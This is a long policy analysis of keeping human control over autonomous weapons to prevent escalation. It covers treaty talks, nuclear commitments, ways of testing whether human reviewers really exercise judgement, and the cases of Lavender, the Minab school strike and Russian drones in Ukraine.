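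The phrase would still not require approval of each attack. A report that the group adopted by consensus in 2023 lists measures for complying with humanitarian law, including limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of an operation. A captain could apply all of these limits before an operation begins. The talks are also mainly about protecting people from unlawful attacks, so escalation between governments has been a secondary issue.

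The treaty's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without agreement on binding rules. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations. The conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them could block a stronger result.

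Supporters of a treaty want rules before the weapons become too common to regulate. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that technology was moving faster than diplomacy. Activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language, and the Associated Press reported that both countries want more freedom to develop the weapons. Both have argued that existing law applies, and American officials have added that more accurate weapons could reduce civilian deaths.

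Even a cautious government has reason to hesitate over a rule about what the human does, because compliance is hard to verify. A drone that waits for approval may look the same from outside as one that doesn't, and differ by one software setting. A country that followed the rule could not easily tell whether its rival did too. This objection is weaker against a ban on, say, weapons that target people, because their use would at least leave evidence on the battlefield.

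### The exception for nuclear weapons

Some governments have committed to human control over the use of nuclear weapons, though they reject such a requirement for other weapons. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review committed the country to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to begin or end nuclear use. Britain and France joined a similar commitment that year. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia does not appear to have made an equivalent commitment.

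The 2022 wording is broader than the two presidents' 2024 statement. It covers actions that inform the decision, which would include judging whether a warning of attack is genuine, as Petrov did. Because the 2024 statement covers only the decision itself, a president who ordered a launch after software wrongly reported incoming missiles would still have complied with it.

These commitments are also easier to undo than they look. Guidance accompanying Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security forbade agencies to remove the human from these nuclear decisions, but Trump's June memorandum rescinded both documents. Nothing in the new memorandum suggests that the administration wants to automate a launch, and the policy or classified annex ordered by the memorandum may restore the ban. A defence act that Congress passed in 2024 also states a policy that AI should not compromise the principle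 of requiring human action to carry out a president's nuclear decision, but it contains no specific prohibition.

The Senate committee's text for 2027 would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", a ban that members of both parties had sought in 2023. The committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to also ban using AI to choose targets for nuclear weapons.

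States may accept a human in the loop for nuclear weapons partly because one mistake could kill millions. That can't be the whole reason, since they have been slow to accept one for conventional attacks that might lead to nuclear war. A bigger reason is that the promise hampers nuclear forces less than conventional ones. A country whose submarines can retaliate after an attack loses little if its president takes another ten minutes, while a destroyer that waits another minute for approval may sink. Nuclear decisions are also rare and already belong to one leader, so the promise changes almost nothing about how nuclear forces operate, whereas an air defence crew may have dozens of contacts to deal with at once.

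North Korea fits this explanation. It has reason to doubt that its leaders and weapons would survive a first strike, and in 2022 it adopted a law under which its forces would launch nuclear weapons automatically if an attack endangered their command system. If a launch required a living leader's approval, a first strike could leave the country unable to retaliate.

All these promises concern a country's control over its own nuclear weapons and don't cover a conventional attack on another country's. If an American autonomous drone found a Chinese launcher that might be carrying a nuclear or a conventional warhead, Directive 3000.09 would apply, but no rule specific to nuclear weapons would require anyone to approve the shot.

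## Choosing between approval, supervision and limits set in advance

The law largely lets a navy choose between approval, supervision and limits set in advance, or combine them. Each prevents different kinds of escalation, though none will stop a government that wants to escalate.

### What each one can catch

Only approval lets a person consider the latest news before every shot. If an officer has just heard that the two governments have opened talks, she can refuse to fire at a patrol plane even though the software has identified it correctly. That prevents inadvertent escalation. She may also prevent accidental escalation by noticing that a supposed missile is a jet. Approval also slows a flash war, because her side returns fire only as fast as she can decide.

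Approval requires time, a reliable link and enough officers to review every proposal. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) calls it paradoxical to field autonomous systems and then restrict them to meet requirements for human control. That objection is fair for a gun that shoots at incoming missiles, but weak for a drone boat that can wait an hour for an answer. *LERA* (2026), a paper on automated systems in general, warns that under urgent conditions people may bypass approvals, downgrade them or record them afterwards. A captain who expects a large raid can legitimately bypass them by switching the system to automatic.

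Supervision suits mistakes that unfold slowly. If a system fires at three fishing boats in an hour, a supervisor can stop it before it fires at a fourth. She can also end her own side's part in a flash war. Supervision adds little delay because the weapon can fire without her approval, but this also means she will rarely stop a fast first mistake.

Limits set in advance work even when nobody is watching and every communications link is down. A commander can keep a weapon out of an airliner corridor, forbid it to attack launchers that might carry nuclear missiles, or cap its shots. A cap is especially useful against a flash war, because a weapon allowed four shots stops after four, whatever the other side's software does. But limits also prevent some justified attacks, and some depend on what the weapon can recognise. A ban on attacking nuclear launchers is useless if the weapon can't tell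 them from conventional ones, though a commander can still keep it out of the valley where the enemy parks both.

An adversary can also learn the limits. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) notes that a rival may deliberately provoke an uncrewed system to see how it reacts. A rival that discovers the system fires at 5 km can stay 5.1 km away for a week without being fired on.

### A rough test for approval

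Suppose that a weapon would carry out every attack it proposes if nobody reviewed them. A fraction *p* of the proposals are wrongly escalatory, meaning that they would widen the conflict when the government had no wish to, and each one costs *E*. An officer who catches a fraction *c* of these saves *p × c × E* per proposal on average. She also wrongly vetoes a fraction *f* of the other attacks, and each wrong veto costs *D*, the cost of a missed defence. Waiting for her adds an average cost of *d*. Approval is better than no review when:

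*p × c × E > (1 − p) × f × D + d*

To illustrate with hypothetical values, let *p* be 0.02, *c* 0.5, *E* 100, *f* 0.05 and *D* 10. The officer then prevents an average of 1 unit of harm per proposal and causes 0.49 through wrong vetoes, so approval is worthwhile if the harm from delay, *d*, is below 0.51. Since a missed defence does 10 units of harm, delay can ruin up to about one defence in 20. If she catches only a tenth of the escalatory attacks, she prevents 0.2 units of harm, less than the 0.49 she causes, so approval is not worthwhile even if she decides instantly. She has to catch about a quarter to break even.

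Supervision can be better than approval even when approval passes this test. As in the earlier veto calculation, suppose a supervisor has the same judgement but can act in time in only half of cases. She saves 0.5, loses about 0.25 and causes no delay, for a net gain of about 0.25. Approval gains 0.51 minus *d*, so it beats supervision only if delay ruins fewer than about one defence in 40.

Nobody knows the value of *p* for any weapon, since nobody can tell which vetoes prevented a war, and *p* can change within a day as relations change. *E* is even harder to estimate because a few disasters dominate the average. If 99 in 100 wrongly escalatory attacks lead to a protest, with a harm of 1, and the other one starts a war, with a harm of 9,900, the average harm is about 100. If only one in 1,000 starts a war, the average falls to about 11, and approval is no longer worthwhile. Planners can't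 tell from history which of those rates is right.

*E* is hard to estimate even for a famous case. In August 1964, bad weather and false radar returns convinced American officials that North Vietnamese torpedo boats had attacked US ships in the Gulf of Tonkin, and the United States escalated. CNAS treats the incident as perhaps the best example of somewhat inadvertent escalation, but adds that the defence secretary appears to have lied to Congress to advance his own agenda. An estimate of *E* would therefore depend on how much of the Vietnam War is attributed to the false radar returns.

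The test is more useful for sorting attacks than for judging a whole weapon. When *p* is 0.02, 20 of 1,000 proposals are wrongly escalatory. Suppose 19 of those are among 100 proposals to fire at crewed ships and aircraft. For that group *p* is 0.19, so the officer saves 9.5 per proposal and loses only about 0.4 through wrong vetoes. Approval is then worthwhile even if delay ruins most of the defences. Among the other 900 proposals she saves about 0.06 and loses 0.5, so she should leave them alone. A planner who can't measure *p* may still be able to use the earlier screening questions to tell which group has the higher *p*.

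### The case for deciding earlier

Michael Santoro distrusts late overrides, so he argues in his Modern War Institute essay that the important judgement belongs in a weapon's design. He imagines that intelligence has linked a threat to a white van. Any white van could be harmless, so soldiers look at its movements, timing and distance from known threats. Santoro argues that if those cues are systematic enough to guide a soldier, engineers can in principle build them into a model. If they aren't, the soldier is relying on intuition, which stress and fatigue distort.

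He also thinks soldiers under fire should not decide how many missed threats to accept to spare more civilians. People would answer that question differently, and he thinks the choice belongs to those who write doctrine and rules of engagement and are politically accountable for them. He answers the objection that war is too unpredictable for rules by arguing that one frightened person is unlikely to do better in a situation too strange for a model trained on extensive data.

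Santoro's reply works in the case he describes, where the operator has only the information the system has. In a crisis, the officer may have no better view of the van, or of the plane on the radar, but she may have heard that the talks have started. In that case, the acceptable balance between the two errors has changed since the designers set it. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) reports growing agreement that people can exercise their judgement before deployment, but argues that the chain of decisions leading to an attack still needs some minimum of human agency.

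Still, a commander who hears the news about the talks can tighten the limits on every weapon at once, even if the officer watching a particular shot hasn't heard it. So the objection to early limits applies to limits that nobody revises. If a commander reviews them every 12 hours, they will be out of date for an average of six hours after a sudden change, compared with 30 minutes if the reviews are hourly. Permission to fire could also expire unless somebody renews it, so that if headquarters forgot to update the orders, the weapon would stop firing instead of following old ones. During a real attack, an expired permission could lead to the loss of a ship, so this feature suits a crisis better than a war.

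### Hold, tight and free

American air defence already has a way to change limits during an operation. The Joint Chiefs of Staff define a weapons control status as a measure that a commander declares for a particular area and time, based on the rules of engagement. The status sets the conditions under which fighters and surface-based air defence weapons may engage threats.

Crews operate under one of three statuses. Under "weapons hold", they fire only in self-defence or on a specific order. Under "weapons tight", they may fire at targets they have positively identified as hostile. Under "weapons free", they may fire at anything they have not positively identified as friendly. An airliner with a broken radio would be in much more danger from a ship at weapons free than from one at weapons tight.

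In an opinion piece for The Blaze, Will Thibeau of the Claremont Institute, a conservative think tank, proposes applying these statuses to autonomous weapons. The permitted status would depend on how hard it is to tell targets from bystanders. In downtown Tehran, the weapons would be at hold, and a person would authorise each attack. In a declared conflict zone in the Taiwan Strait with little civilian traffic, they could be at tight or free. Thibeau points out that each status has a name and everyone knows which commander is responsible for it.

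That is an advantage, but how easily a weapon can identify a target is a poor guide to the risk of escalation. A Chinese destroyer is large and easy to recognise, and sinking one could be the most dangerous thing an American commander ever does. Thibeau assumes that the fighting has already begun, when sinking a destroyer might change less. In the crisis beforehand, his criterion would allow the loosest status where a political misjudgement would do the most harm. The status should depend on the likely reaction to an attack as well as on the difficulty of identification.

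A weapons hold order also leaves room to fire in self-defence. The U.S. Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025) notes that the right of self-defence is part of all weapon control procedures. When a crew is at weapons hold, people decide whether an aircraft is attacking them. If software makes that decision, a single false label is enough to permit firing despite the hold. A navy that puts autonomous weapons at hold therefore has to specify whether the software may authorise fire in self-defence.

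The U.S. Air Force also says that commanders may delegate authority over the status to the tactical level. Delegation speeds up both tightening and loosening, though only tightening is urgent for preventing escalation. A navy could let any watch officer tighten the status and reserve loosening it for a senior commander.

### Checkpoints and ways back in

A weapon can also run by itself until it reaches a decision that needs a person. In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026), both of the Pentagon's National Defense University, propose compulsory human checkpoints "at defined escalation thresholds" and auditable records of each decision. In a stricter 2025 essay for the Institute for National Strategic Studies, they called for human approval whenever a system designates or engages a target, and accepted some delay in exchange for better discernment.

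Annett and Giordano do not define the thresholds. They also want deeper human involvement when the risk is high and more autonomy when time is short, without explaining what to do when both are true, as when an unidentified aircraft dives towards a ship.

Engineers who build AI agents have tried to define such thresholds for office software. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes triggers that halt an agent and call a person if, for example, an action is irreversible or the agent's confidence falls below a set level. Neither of these triggers works well for weapons. Almost every attack is irreversible, so the first would stop nearly all of them. The second would miss errors made with high confidence, such as Petrov's false alarm.

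A checkpoint works only if the weapon can detect that it has reached one. If designers added the checkpoint because the software has poor political judgement, they can't rely on that software to recognise a politically sensitive target. They can use triggers that are simple to measure, such as the first shot of a patrol, a third shot within an hour, or a position close to another country's waters. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) adds that ambiguous or high-consequence cases should go automatically to a higher level of review. A headquarters is more likely than a watch officer to know about the talks, but each level of review uses up more of the available time.

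Checkpoints depend on the weapon to alert a person, but someone with new information may also need to intervene without being asked. In the Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop*, the lawyer Eric Talbot Jensen and the law student Carolyn Sharp argue that states should build command pathways into fully autonomous weapons so that people can re-enter the decision. They expect operators to be hesitant to intervene, and increasingly so as the weapons become more accurate, so they want armed forces to encourage intervention when circumstances call for it.

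Jensen and Sharp would also hold people responsible for an unjustified intervention that makes matters worse, but not for a justified one, whatever its result. The distinction is fair, but an officer already risks more blame for a veto than for letting the system fire. The prospect of an inquiry into her reasons could further discourage her from intervening. A navy could reduce the imbalance by also investigating officers who had good reason to intervene and didn't.

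### What the officer has to see

If a display shows only a red symbol and a button to fire, the officer can judge little except whether to trust the symbol. To judge escalation, she first needs to know how uncertain the identification is and what it rests on. If the display reads "Missile, 70 per cent, based on speed and an unanswered query", she can see that the missing reply has already been counted and avoid treating it as fresh evidence, a mistake the Patriot crew made in 2003. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* proposes that personnel also be able to see which model, data and rules shaped an output. That information is valuable before a watch or after an incident, but it is too much to read in the 16 seconds that the time-budget formula gave for a fast missile.

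She also needs an estimate of how the adversary would interpret the attack. No sensor measures that, so analysts would have to write the estimate before her watch and update it. It might be as short as "They lost a drone on Monday and have promised to answer the next loss." A language model could draft it faster, but the wargames showed how much a model's assessment of a crisis can depend on wording.

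The display should then list the alternatives to attack, such as a radio warning, jamming, turning away or accepting the loss of a drone, with the time left for each. Otherwise she is choosing only between firing and not firing. Annett and Giordano warn that a machine that selects the options can narrow what people consider before they begin to deliberate. The list should therefore be short and familiar from training, and she should be free to add to it.

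*AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2023) studied AI in nuclear command systems, and one of its most pronounced findings was how far participants discounted information from AI decision-support tools. This is the opposite of automation bias, in which people trust a system too much. Designers therefore can't rely only on adding warnings to the display, because officers may already trust it too little.

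### What experts chose in the UNIDIR exercises

UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, held six table-top exercises between September 2020 and June 2021 with 198 experts from 75 countries. *Table-Top Exercises on the Human Element and Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Persi Paoli, Spazian and Anand, 2021) describes four scenarios, all set in a land war between two states. They differed in the kind of target, whether the attacker knew its location and how much danger civilians were in.

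The experts considered five steps: finding the target, fixing and tracking it, making the final checks, engaging it and assessing the result. For each step, they chose among direct human control, a human in the loop, a human on the loop and no human involvement. Few wanted either extreme at every step. They were most willing to let machines find and track targets, and they generally wanted the strictest control over engaging them. The exception was a target in a known location with little or no risk to civilians, for which they split almost equally among the four options.

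The lawyers tended to be more cautious than the military and technical experts. In scenarios where civilians were in danger, more of the lawyers wanted direct control over the final checks, while the others also considered a human in the loop acceptable. Several experts accepted vetoes as well as approvals in some circumstances, but they assumed that operators could communicate with the weapon at all times. Some military experts saw the ability to operate without a communication link as an important advantage of autonomy, while others said that commanders would lose track of the weapon and be unable to intervene.

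These results show what experts considered feasible, useful or lawful, but little about how to prevent escalation. The war had already started in every scenario, and some participants said they needed to know more about the enemy and the wider situation. The exercises also covered only the execution of an attack, not earlier decisions such as setting rules of engagement, so nobody could compare limits set in advance with approval or supervision.

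Persi Paoli and colleagues found that the autonomy people consider appropriate at one step may depend on how much the machine has at the other steps. An officer who approves an attack after software has found, tracked and checked the target has much less information to judge by than one who made the checks herself.

### A game about rules for one side

Limits can also reassure the other side if it knows about them. CNAS and the Hoover Institution tested this idea in a game about uncrewed vehicles. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* is an account of the game by a participant whose organisation had given CNAS 100,000 dollars for the project. In the scenario, set in 2030, China is holding live-fire exercises in the Spratly Islands, and the United States sends ships and aircraft to support the Philippines. Both sides have many autonomous systems in the area. Different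 groups of players imagined how the crisis would develop under different rules agreed or announced beforehand.

The players concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for uncrewed vehicles even if China refused to, according to Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon*. Tom Shugart, the retired submarine commander who convened the game, said the United States would give up little because it would probably program its vehicles that way anyway. He added that a public declaration would put pressure on Beijing, and that if Chinese vehicles behaved unpredictably, at least the American ones would not add to the confusion.

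The experts were judging rules they had just been discussing, and their judgement can't show that the rules would prevent a war. Shugart (2024), in *Uncrewed but Confident*, writes that exercises indicate such measures may be ineffective in a full-blown crisis. He thinks uncrewed vehicles might still help then by giving governments a "half-rung" on the escalation ladder, something they can attack or lose without anyone being killed.

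The rules would also have to concern things the other side can observe. CNAS considers a vehicle's position, markings, lights, broadcasts and visible weapons verifiable, but not how it will respond to an attack. This weakens one of the workshop's more attractive ideas, a "shoot second" declaration that armed autonomous systems will return fire but never fire first, because a rival has to trust that promise until shooting starts. Even if both sides make the promise and keep it, a single malfunction could set off an exchange in which each believes it is shooting second.

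### Twelve vessels in a contested strait

Suppose a navy sends 12 armed uncrewed vessels to patrol a strait that a rival government claims. The two countries are not at war, and ferries, fishing boats and airliners cross every day. Officers ashore watch the vessels over a satellite link.

Before the patrol, the commander bars the vessels from the waters nearest the rival's coast and sets their weapons to hold, except to intercept missiles that are about to hit a vessel. He allows each vessel two interceptions before a person must renew its permission. The vessels could still fire 24 shots in one minute if the software makes the same mistake on all of them, so he also divides the patrol into three groups and activates the exception in only one group at a time. That caps the total at eight, and the vessels don't have to communicate. His government announces that the vessels will not fire first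 at any ship or aircraft, and publishes the signal they will broadcast if it loses control of them.

| Event | Who decides | What happens if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| A missile is about to hit a vessel | The software, with an officer supervising | The vessel intercepts it, if its limits allow |
| A drone follows a vessel | An officer ashore, who can approve jamming | The vessel continues its patrol |
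| A crewed boat tries to tow a vessel away | An officer ashore, who consults headquarters | The vessel holds fire and the boat takes it |
| A crewed aircraft or warship approaches | A senior commander, who must approve any shot | The vessel holds fire, even if this means losing it |
| The link fails | Nobody can intervene | The vessel switches off its weapons and broadcasts the signal |

Requiring approval to fire at crewed craft risks little here because nobody is aboard the vessels. If losing one counts as a loss of 1 instead of the 10 used in the earlier test, wrong vetoes add only about 0.05 to the average loss per proposal. Approval is then worthwhile even if the officer catches just a tenth of the escalatory attacks, provided that delay adds less than 0.15. If the vessels are screening a crewed ship, *D* rises again and the commander has to reconsider.

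On the third day the two governments agree to talks, and headquarters withdraws the exception for missiles. Eleven vessels acknowledge the order, but the twelfth does not. The officers treat it as out of control, warn ships in the area and tell the rival's navy which vessel it is. They may not know whom to call unless the two states have an arrangement like the Autonomous Incidents Agreement that Horowitz has proposed, through which states would share information about the deployment of autonomous systems. His proposal is modelled on the 1972 agreement that reduced collisions between American and Soviet warships.

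The rival could also jam the link. Persi Paoli and colleagues describe military drones that start a countdown when they lose contact, then fly to a preset area, circle there and eventually return to base. If the vessels did the same, the rival could clear the strait without firing a shot. The commander can avoid this by separating permission to stay from permission to fire, so that a vessel without a link keeps patrolling with its weapons off. The rival might then seize several vessels. Patience with such losses can run out, as it did in RAND's game, so the commander and his government should agree before the patrol how many vessels they are prepared to lose and what they will do once they have lost that many.

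## Testing whether human judgement works in practice

The plan for the 12 vessels leaves decisions about crewed boats, aircraft and warships to people ashore, but nobody yet knows whether those people would refuse to approve a bad attack. Kahn warns that placing a human in front of a machine can create a false sense of security. A log of approved attacks looks the same whether the officer studied each one or approved them all out of habit. An evaluator therefore has to measure what the officer does, and most of the obvious measures can mislead.

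### Time and overrides

Time per decision is the easiest thing to record, and a very short time can show that the officer did not review the information. If reading the display takes 10 seconds and most approvals take 2, most approvals are given without a full reading. A long time is much weaker evidence that the officer did review it, because the officer may have been answering the phone or waiting out a compulsory delay.

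Average decision time can also hide whether an officer responds to the difficulty of a case. Suppose one officer spends 2 seconds on each of 90 obvious missiles and three minutes on each of 10 ambiguous aircraft, while a colleague spends 20 seconds on everything. Both average about 20 seconds, but only the first takes longer over the difficult cases. An evaluator should therefore check whether decision time rises when the evidence conflicts.

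The override rate is the share of the machine's proposals that the reviewer rejects. A low rate could mean that the machine is rarely wrong or that the reviewer is inattentive. In the example below, each reviewer sees 1,000 proposals and never rejects a correct one. The evaluator then gives each reviewer 100 more proposals that are deliberately wrong.

| | Good machine, attentive reviewer | Poor machine, inattentive reviewer |
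|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals among the 1,000 | 2 | 40 |
| Proposals rejected | 2 | 2 |
| Override rate | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Wrong attacks approved | 0 | 38 |
| Planted errors caught, out of 100 | 90 | 5 |

The two reviewers have identical override rates, but the planted errors reveal the difference between them. They also let us estimate how many real errors the machine made. If the inattentive reviewer catches 5 per cent of errors and rejected two real ones, the machine probably made about 2 ÷ 0.05 = 40. This estimate is very rough because it rests on two rejections, and it assumes that the planted errors are as hard to notice as the real ones.

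### Planting errors without causing an accident

Airports already test screeners with software that adds pictures of guns and bombs to X-ray images of real luggage, then tells the screener that the picture was fake once she has responded. Planting errors is harder with weapons, because an error that the officer misses must never reach the launcher. It could also confuse everybody else, as a training tape did in 1979 when a technician put it into a live NORAD computer. Air defence crews should probably face planted errors only on a simulator. For attacks that staff plan hours ahead, an evaluator could add errors to a real target list and remove them before anyone assigns a weapon.

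Planting many errors changes what the evaluator is trying to measure. People find rare targets hard to notice, so an officer who meets a planted error in every tenth proposal will be more alert than one who meets a real error in two of every 1,000. Her score will overstate how well she does on an ordinary watch. Planting fewer errors fixes this but makes the test slow, because the evaluator needs many errors to measure her accuracy precisely. Even if she catches 20 out of 20, she could still be missing about one in seven.

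The test also needs correct proposals that look suspicious, because an officer who rejects everything would catch every planted error. Evaluators can plant only the errors they think of. Before 1983, when a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight on high clouds for missile launches, a Soviet evaluator would have been unlikely to think of that error.

### Agreement between reviewers

Another check is to give the same cases to two officers who can't see each other's answers. If they often disagree, at least one of them is often wrong. If they agree, the result may mean very little. Two officers who each reject 5 per cent of proposals at random will still agree 90.5 per cent of the time, because they both approve nearly everything. Statisticians correct for this with a measure called Cohen's kappa:

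*kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)*

The random pair scores 0. A pair with the same rejection rates who agreed on 97 per cent of cases would score (0.97 − 0.905) ÷ 0.095, or about 0.68.

A high kappa can be misleading if both officers copy the machine's mistaken labels. An evaluator can test for this by showing some officers the radar data with the machine's label and others the same data with a different label or none. It's reasonable for the label to have some influence, since the software may have detected something the officers missed. But if nearly all of them follow whichever label they see, the software is making the decision.

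### Testing judgement about escalation

An officer can score well overall and still miss the errors that matter most, those that risk escalation. Suppose a test contains 100 planted errors. In 95 of them the software has misidentified a contact, and in the other five it has identified the target correctly but attacking it would widen the conflict. An officer who catches all 95 misidentifications and none of the other five scores 95 per cent. Errors that risk escalation need a separate score. They also need enough context for the officer to recognise them, which usually means running an exercise.

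The exercise could put officers on two-hour watches at a simulated air defence console. Evaluators would assign them at random to approval or supervision, with the same software and the same contacts. Most of the watch would be routine, but it would include three kinds of critical event:

- an ambiguous signal, such as a patrol plane that dives towards the ship and turns away after a radio warning;
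- a stand-down message, which arrives on another channel ten minutes before the software proposes an attack under the old orders;
- a neutral party, such as a third country's frigate of the same class as the adversary's.

Each test event should be paired with a version in which firing is right. For example, an approaching plane might turn away in one version, but keep coming and launch a missile in the other. An officer who holds fire in both has shown caution, but not the ability to tell when firing is right.

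Evaluators should also score whether the officer noticed the event, separately from whether the weapon fired. They can pause the simulation just after the event and ask her what the current orders are. The engineer Mica Endsley developed this method for pilots in the 1980s. Here are invented results for 100 stand-down events under each arrangement.

| | Approval | Supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed the message, no shot | 60 | 40 |
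| Noticed it too late to stop the shot | 0 | 25 |
| Did not notice it, no shot | 10 | 0 |
| Did not notice it, weapon fired | 30 | 35 |

Approval prevented 70 wrong shots and supervision prevented 40, although the supervisors noticed the message slightly more often. The supervisors needed more time, so making the software wait would help more than training them to read their messages. The ten approvers who held fire without noticing the message were lucky, and if the missile had been real, their hesitation could have lost the ship. A full comparison would also have to count the real missiles that got through under each arrangement.

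This scoring relies less on the authors' guesses about how a foreign government would react, because it uses facts such as whether a stand-down order was in force or what nationality a frigate was. The exercise tests whether an officer notices information relevant to escalation, but not whether she can predict a rival's response to something nobody has warned her about.

Such a test would also need many officers. If approvers prevented 70 per cent of wrong shots and supervisors 60 per cent, evaluators would need about 360 separate trials of each arrangement to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Giving each officer several critical events would reduce the number of officers needed, but they would soon start to expect a trick.

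### Lavender

Nobody has published such results from a war. Three much-discussed cases from recent conflicts mostly provide evidence about civilian harm and whether human review was real. In all three, governments had already chosen to fight, so the cases are only indirect evidence about whether a person can keep a crisis from widening.

In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing six unnamed intelligence officers, reported on Lavender, software that the Israeli army used in Gaza. Lavender had reportedly marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and added nothing except a stamp of approval. According to the officers, they mainly checked that the target was a man, and the army knew from a sample that about one label in ten was wrong.

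The army denied using AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must examine each target independently. The dispute is therefore about the software's role and the quality of the review, not the software's existence. No outsider has been able to check the 20-second figure against logs.

If the officers' account is right, what the reviewers checked was a bigger problem than how long they spent. Checking that a target is male can catch a woman the software has labelled as a man, but it can't catch a male civilian labelled as a militant, even if the reviewer spends 10 minutes on it instead of 20 seconds. A planted-error test would have revealed this quickly, because the reviewers would have missed nearly every male civilian on the list.

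### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the day the United States and Israel began their campaign against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The school stood on land that had belonged to a military compound. Commercial satellite images show that walls separated the school from the compound by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings.

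The American government had not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike by late September, and President Trump had suggested that Iran was to blame. UN investigators attributed the strike to the United States and found reasonable grounds to conclude that it was a war crime. Most of what is known about events inside the Pentagon comes from unnamed officials involved in its unpublished investigation, whom Bloomberg interviewed for the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

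By their account, the military's main intelligence database still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to that database. Staff entered the site into Maven, a decision-support system made by Palantir, and the site appeared among the recommended targets for the first day. Work on target lists that used to take hours took minutes. Some staff expected Maven to flag out-of-date information, though the officials couldn't explain why.

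Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence of a fault in its software. Before the officials' account appeared, Marijan had noted in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* that reporting pointed to outdated intelligence more than to AI. These claims are compatible. The wrong label came from a database that people had failed to correct, and the software may have worked as designed. But if staff believed that the software checked for stale data, they had less reason to check themselves, and their failure to do so would be an error of omission.

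Other details are still inconsistent. According to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, the New York Times found that targeting officials relied on satellite images about seven years old that did not show the school. Images of that age would date from around 2019, when the football pitch was already there. Either the images were older, they weren't clear enough, or nobody recognised what they showed.

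Targets normally pass through intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. If five reviewers each miss 40 per cent of wrong labels and their mistakes are independent, all five will miss the same wrong label about 1 per cent of the time. But if they all trust the same database entry, together they will miss as many as one reviewer would. A civilian-harm specialist might have assessed the site differently, but cuts had reduced US Central Command's team from ten specialists to one, and no one on the team reviewed the site. The officials told Bloomberg it was unclear whether such a review would have raised questions.

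Before the war, an evaluator could have put a known school on a practice target list, labelled it as a barracks and recorded which stage removed it. The test would also have shown whether Maven flagged old data. Palantir has since added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the work said it had already caught some anomalies. Without a count of the anomalies it missed, this doesn't show how well the feature works. Staff also now have more reason to leave the checking to the software, which makes it more important to test them again.

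### Drones in Ukraine

The claim that autonomous drones have killed soldiers comes from one person, the Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy. He said that in about mid-2024 a group of ten drones near Chasiv Yar cut their communications, searched for targets and attacked Russian soldiers without further human decisions. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the test and that Ukraine officially doesn't field such weapons. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, has said that Ukrainian forces are testing drones in Crimea that select their own targets, but there are no reports of deaths there.

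There is more physical evidence from a Russian attack on 6 July 2026, when a drone exploded near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators concluded that the drone chose its own target, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation. Their grounds were that it had no antenna for an operator's signals and that none of the six or so drones in its group was transmitting. They also found small Nvidia computers in the Russian drones, and said the one in this drone held images of the terrain and code for recognising particular kinds of target.

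Reporters saw the computers in the wreckage of two similar drones, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that they were its product. The article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. A missing antenna doesn't prove that a drone selects its own targets, because it could be flying to fixed coordinates. The code is the best evidence, but the published analysis of it comes from Ukraine, which is at war with the drone's owner.

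It is also debatable whether this drone was fully autonomous. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, operators sent it to a particular gas station to find a propane tank. Under the Pentagon's directive, a missile would be semi-autonomous if it chose among four aircraft that an operator had selected, and choosing among the tanks at one gas station seems similar. The deaths occurred because the drone failed to get around a building and exploded beside it, not because it chose the wrong target. Someone approving the choice of tank wouldn't have prevented that, though a pilot watching a video feed might have.

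An evaluator can't measure override rates or approval times for a drone with no link to an operator, because nobody can override it. They would have to test the people who plan the mission instead, for example by telling them that civilians are sheltering beside the tanks and seeing whether they still launch the drone.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, argues that once a drone is jammed, nobody can verify what it saw or targeted, even after the strike. The Zaporizhzhia investigation suggests that this claim is too strong, since the drone's computer was unencrypted and investigators could read what was on it. But the people who recover a drone are usually the ones it attacked. If a government wanted to show during a crisis that an attack was a malfunction, its adversary might have the only evidence.

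Neither of these attacks is known to have escalated the conflict, though Gerald Mako, who wrote the Small Wars Journal article, worries that autonomous swarms could lead to a flash war. Both attacks happened years into the war, when the two sides were already attacking each other daily.

### Records that nobody has published

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of the campaign. Outsiders don't know how many proposed targets reviewers rejected, at what stage or for what reason. They don't know this about other campaigns either, because no military publishes a regular count of vetoes or near misses.

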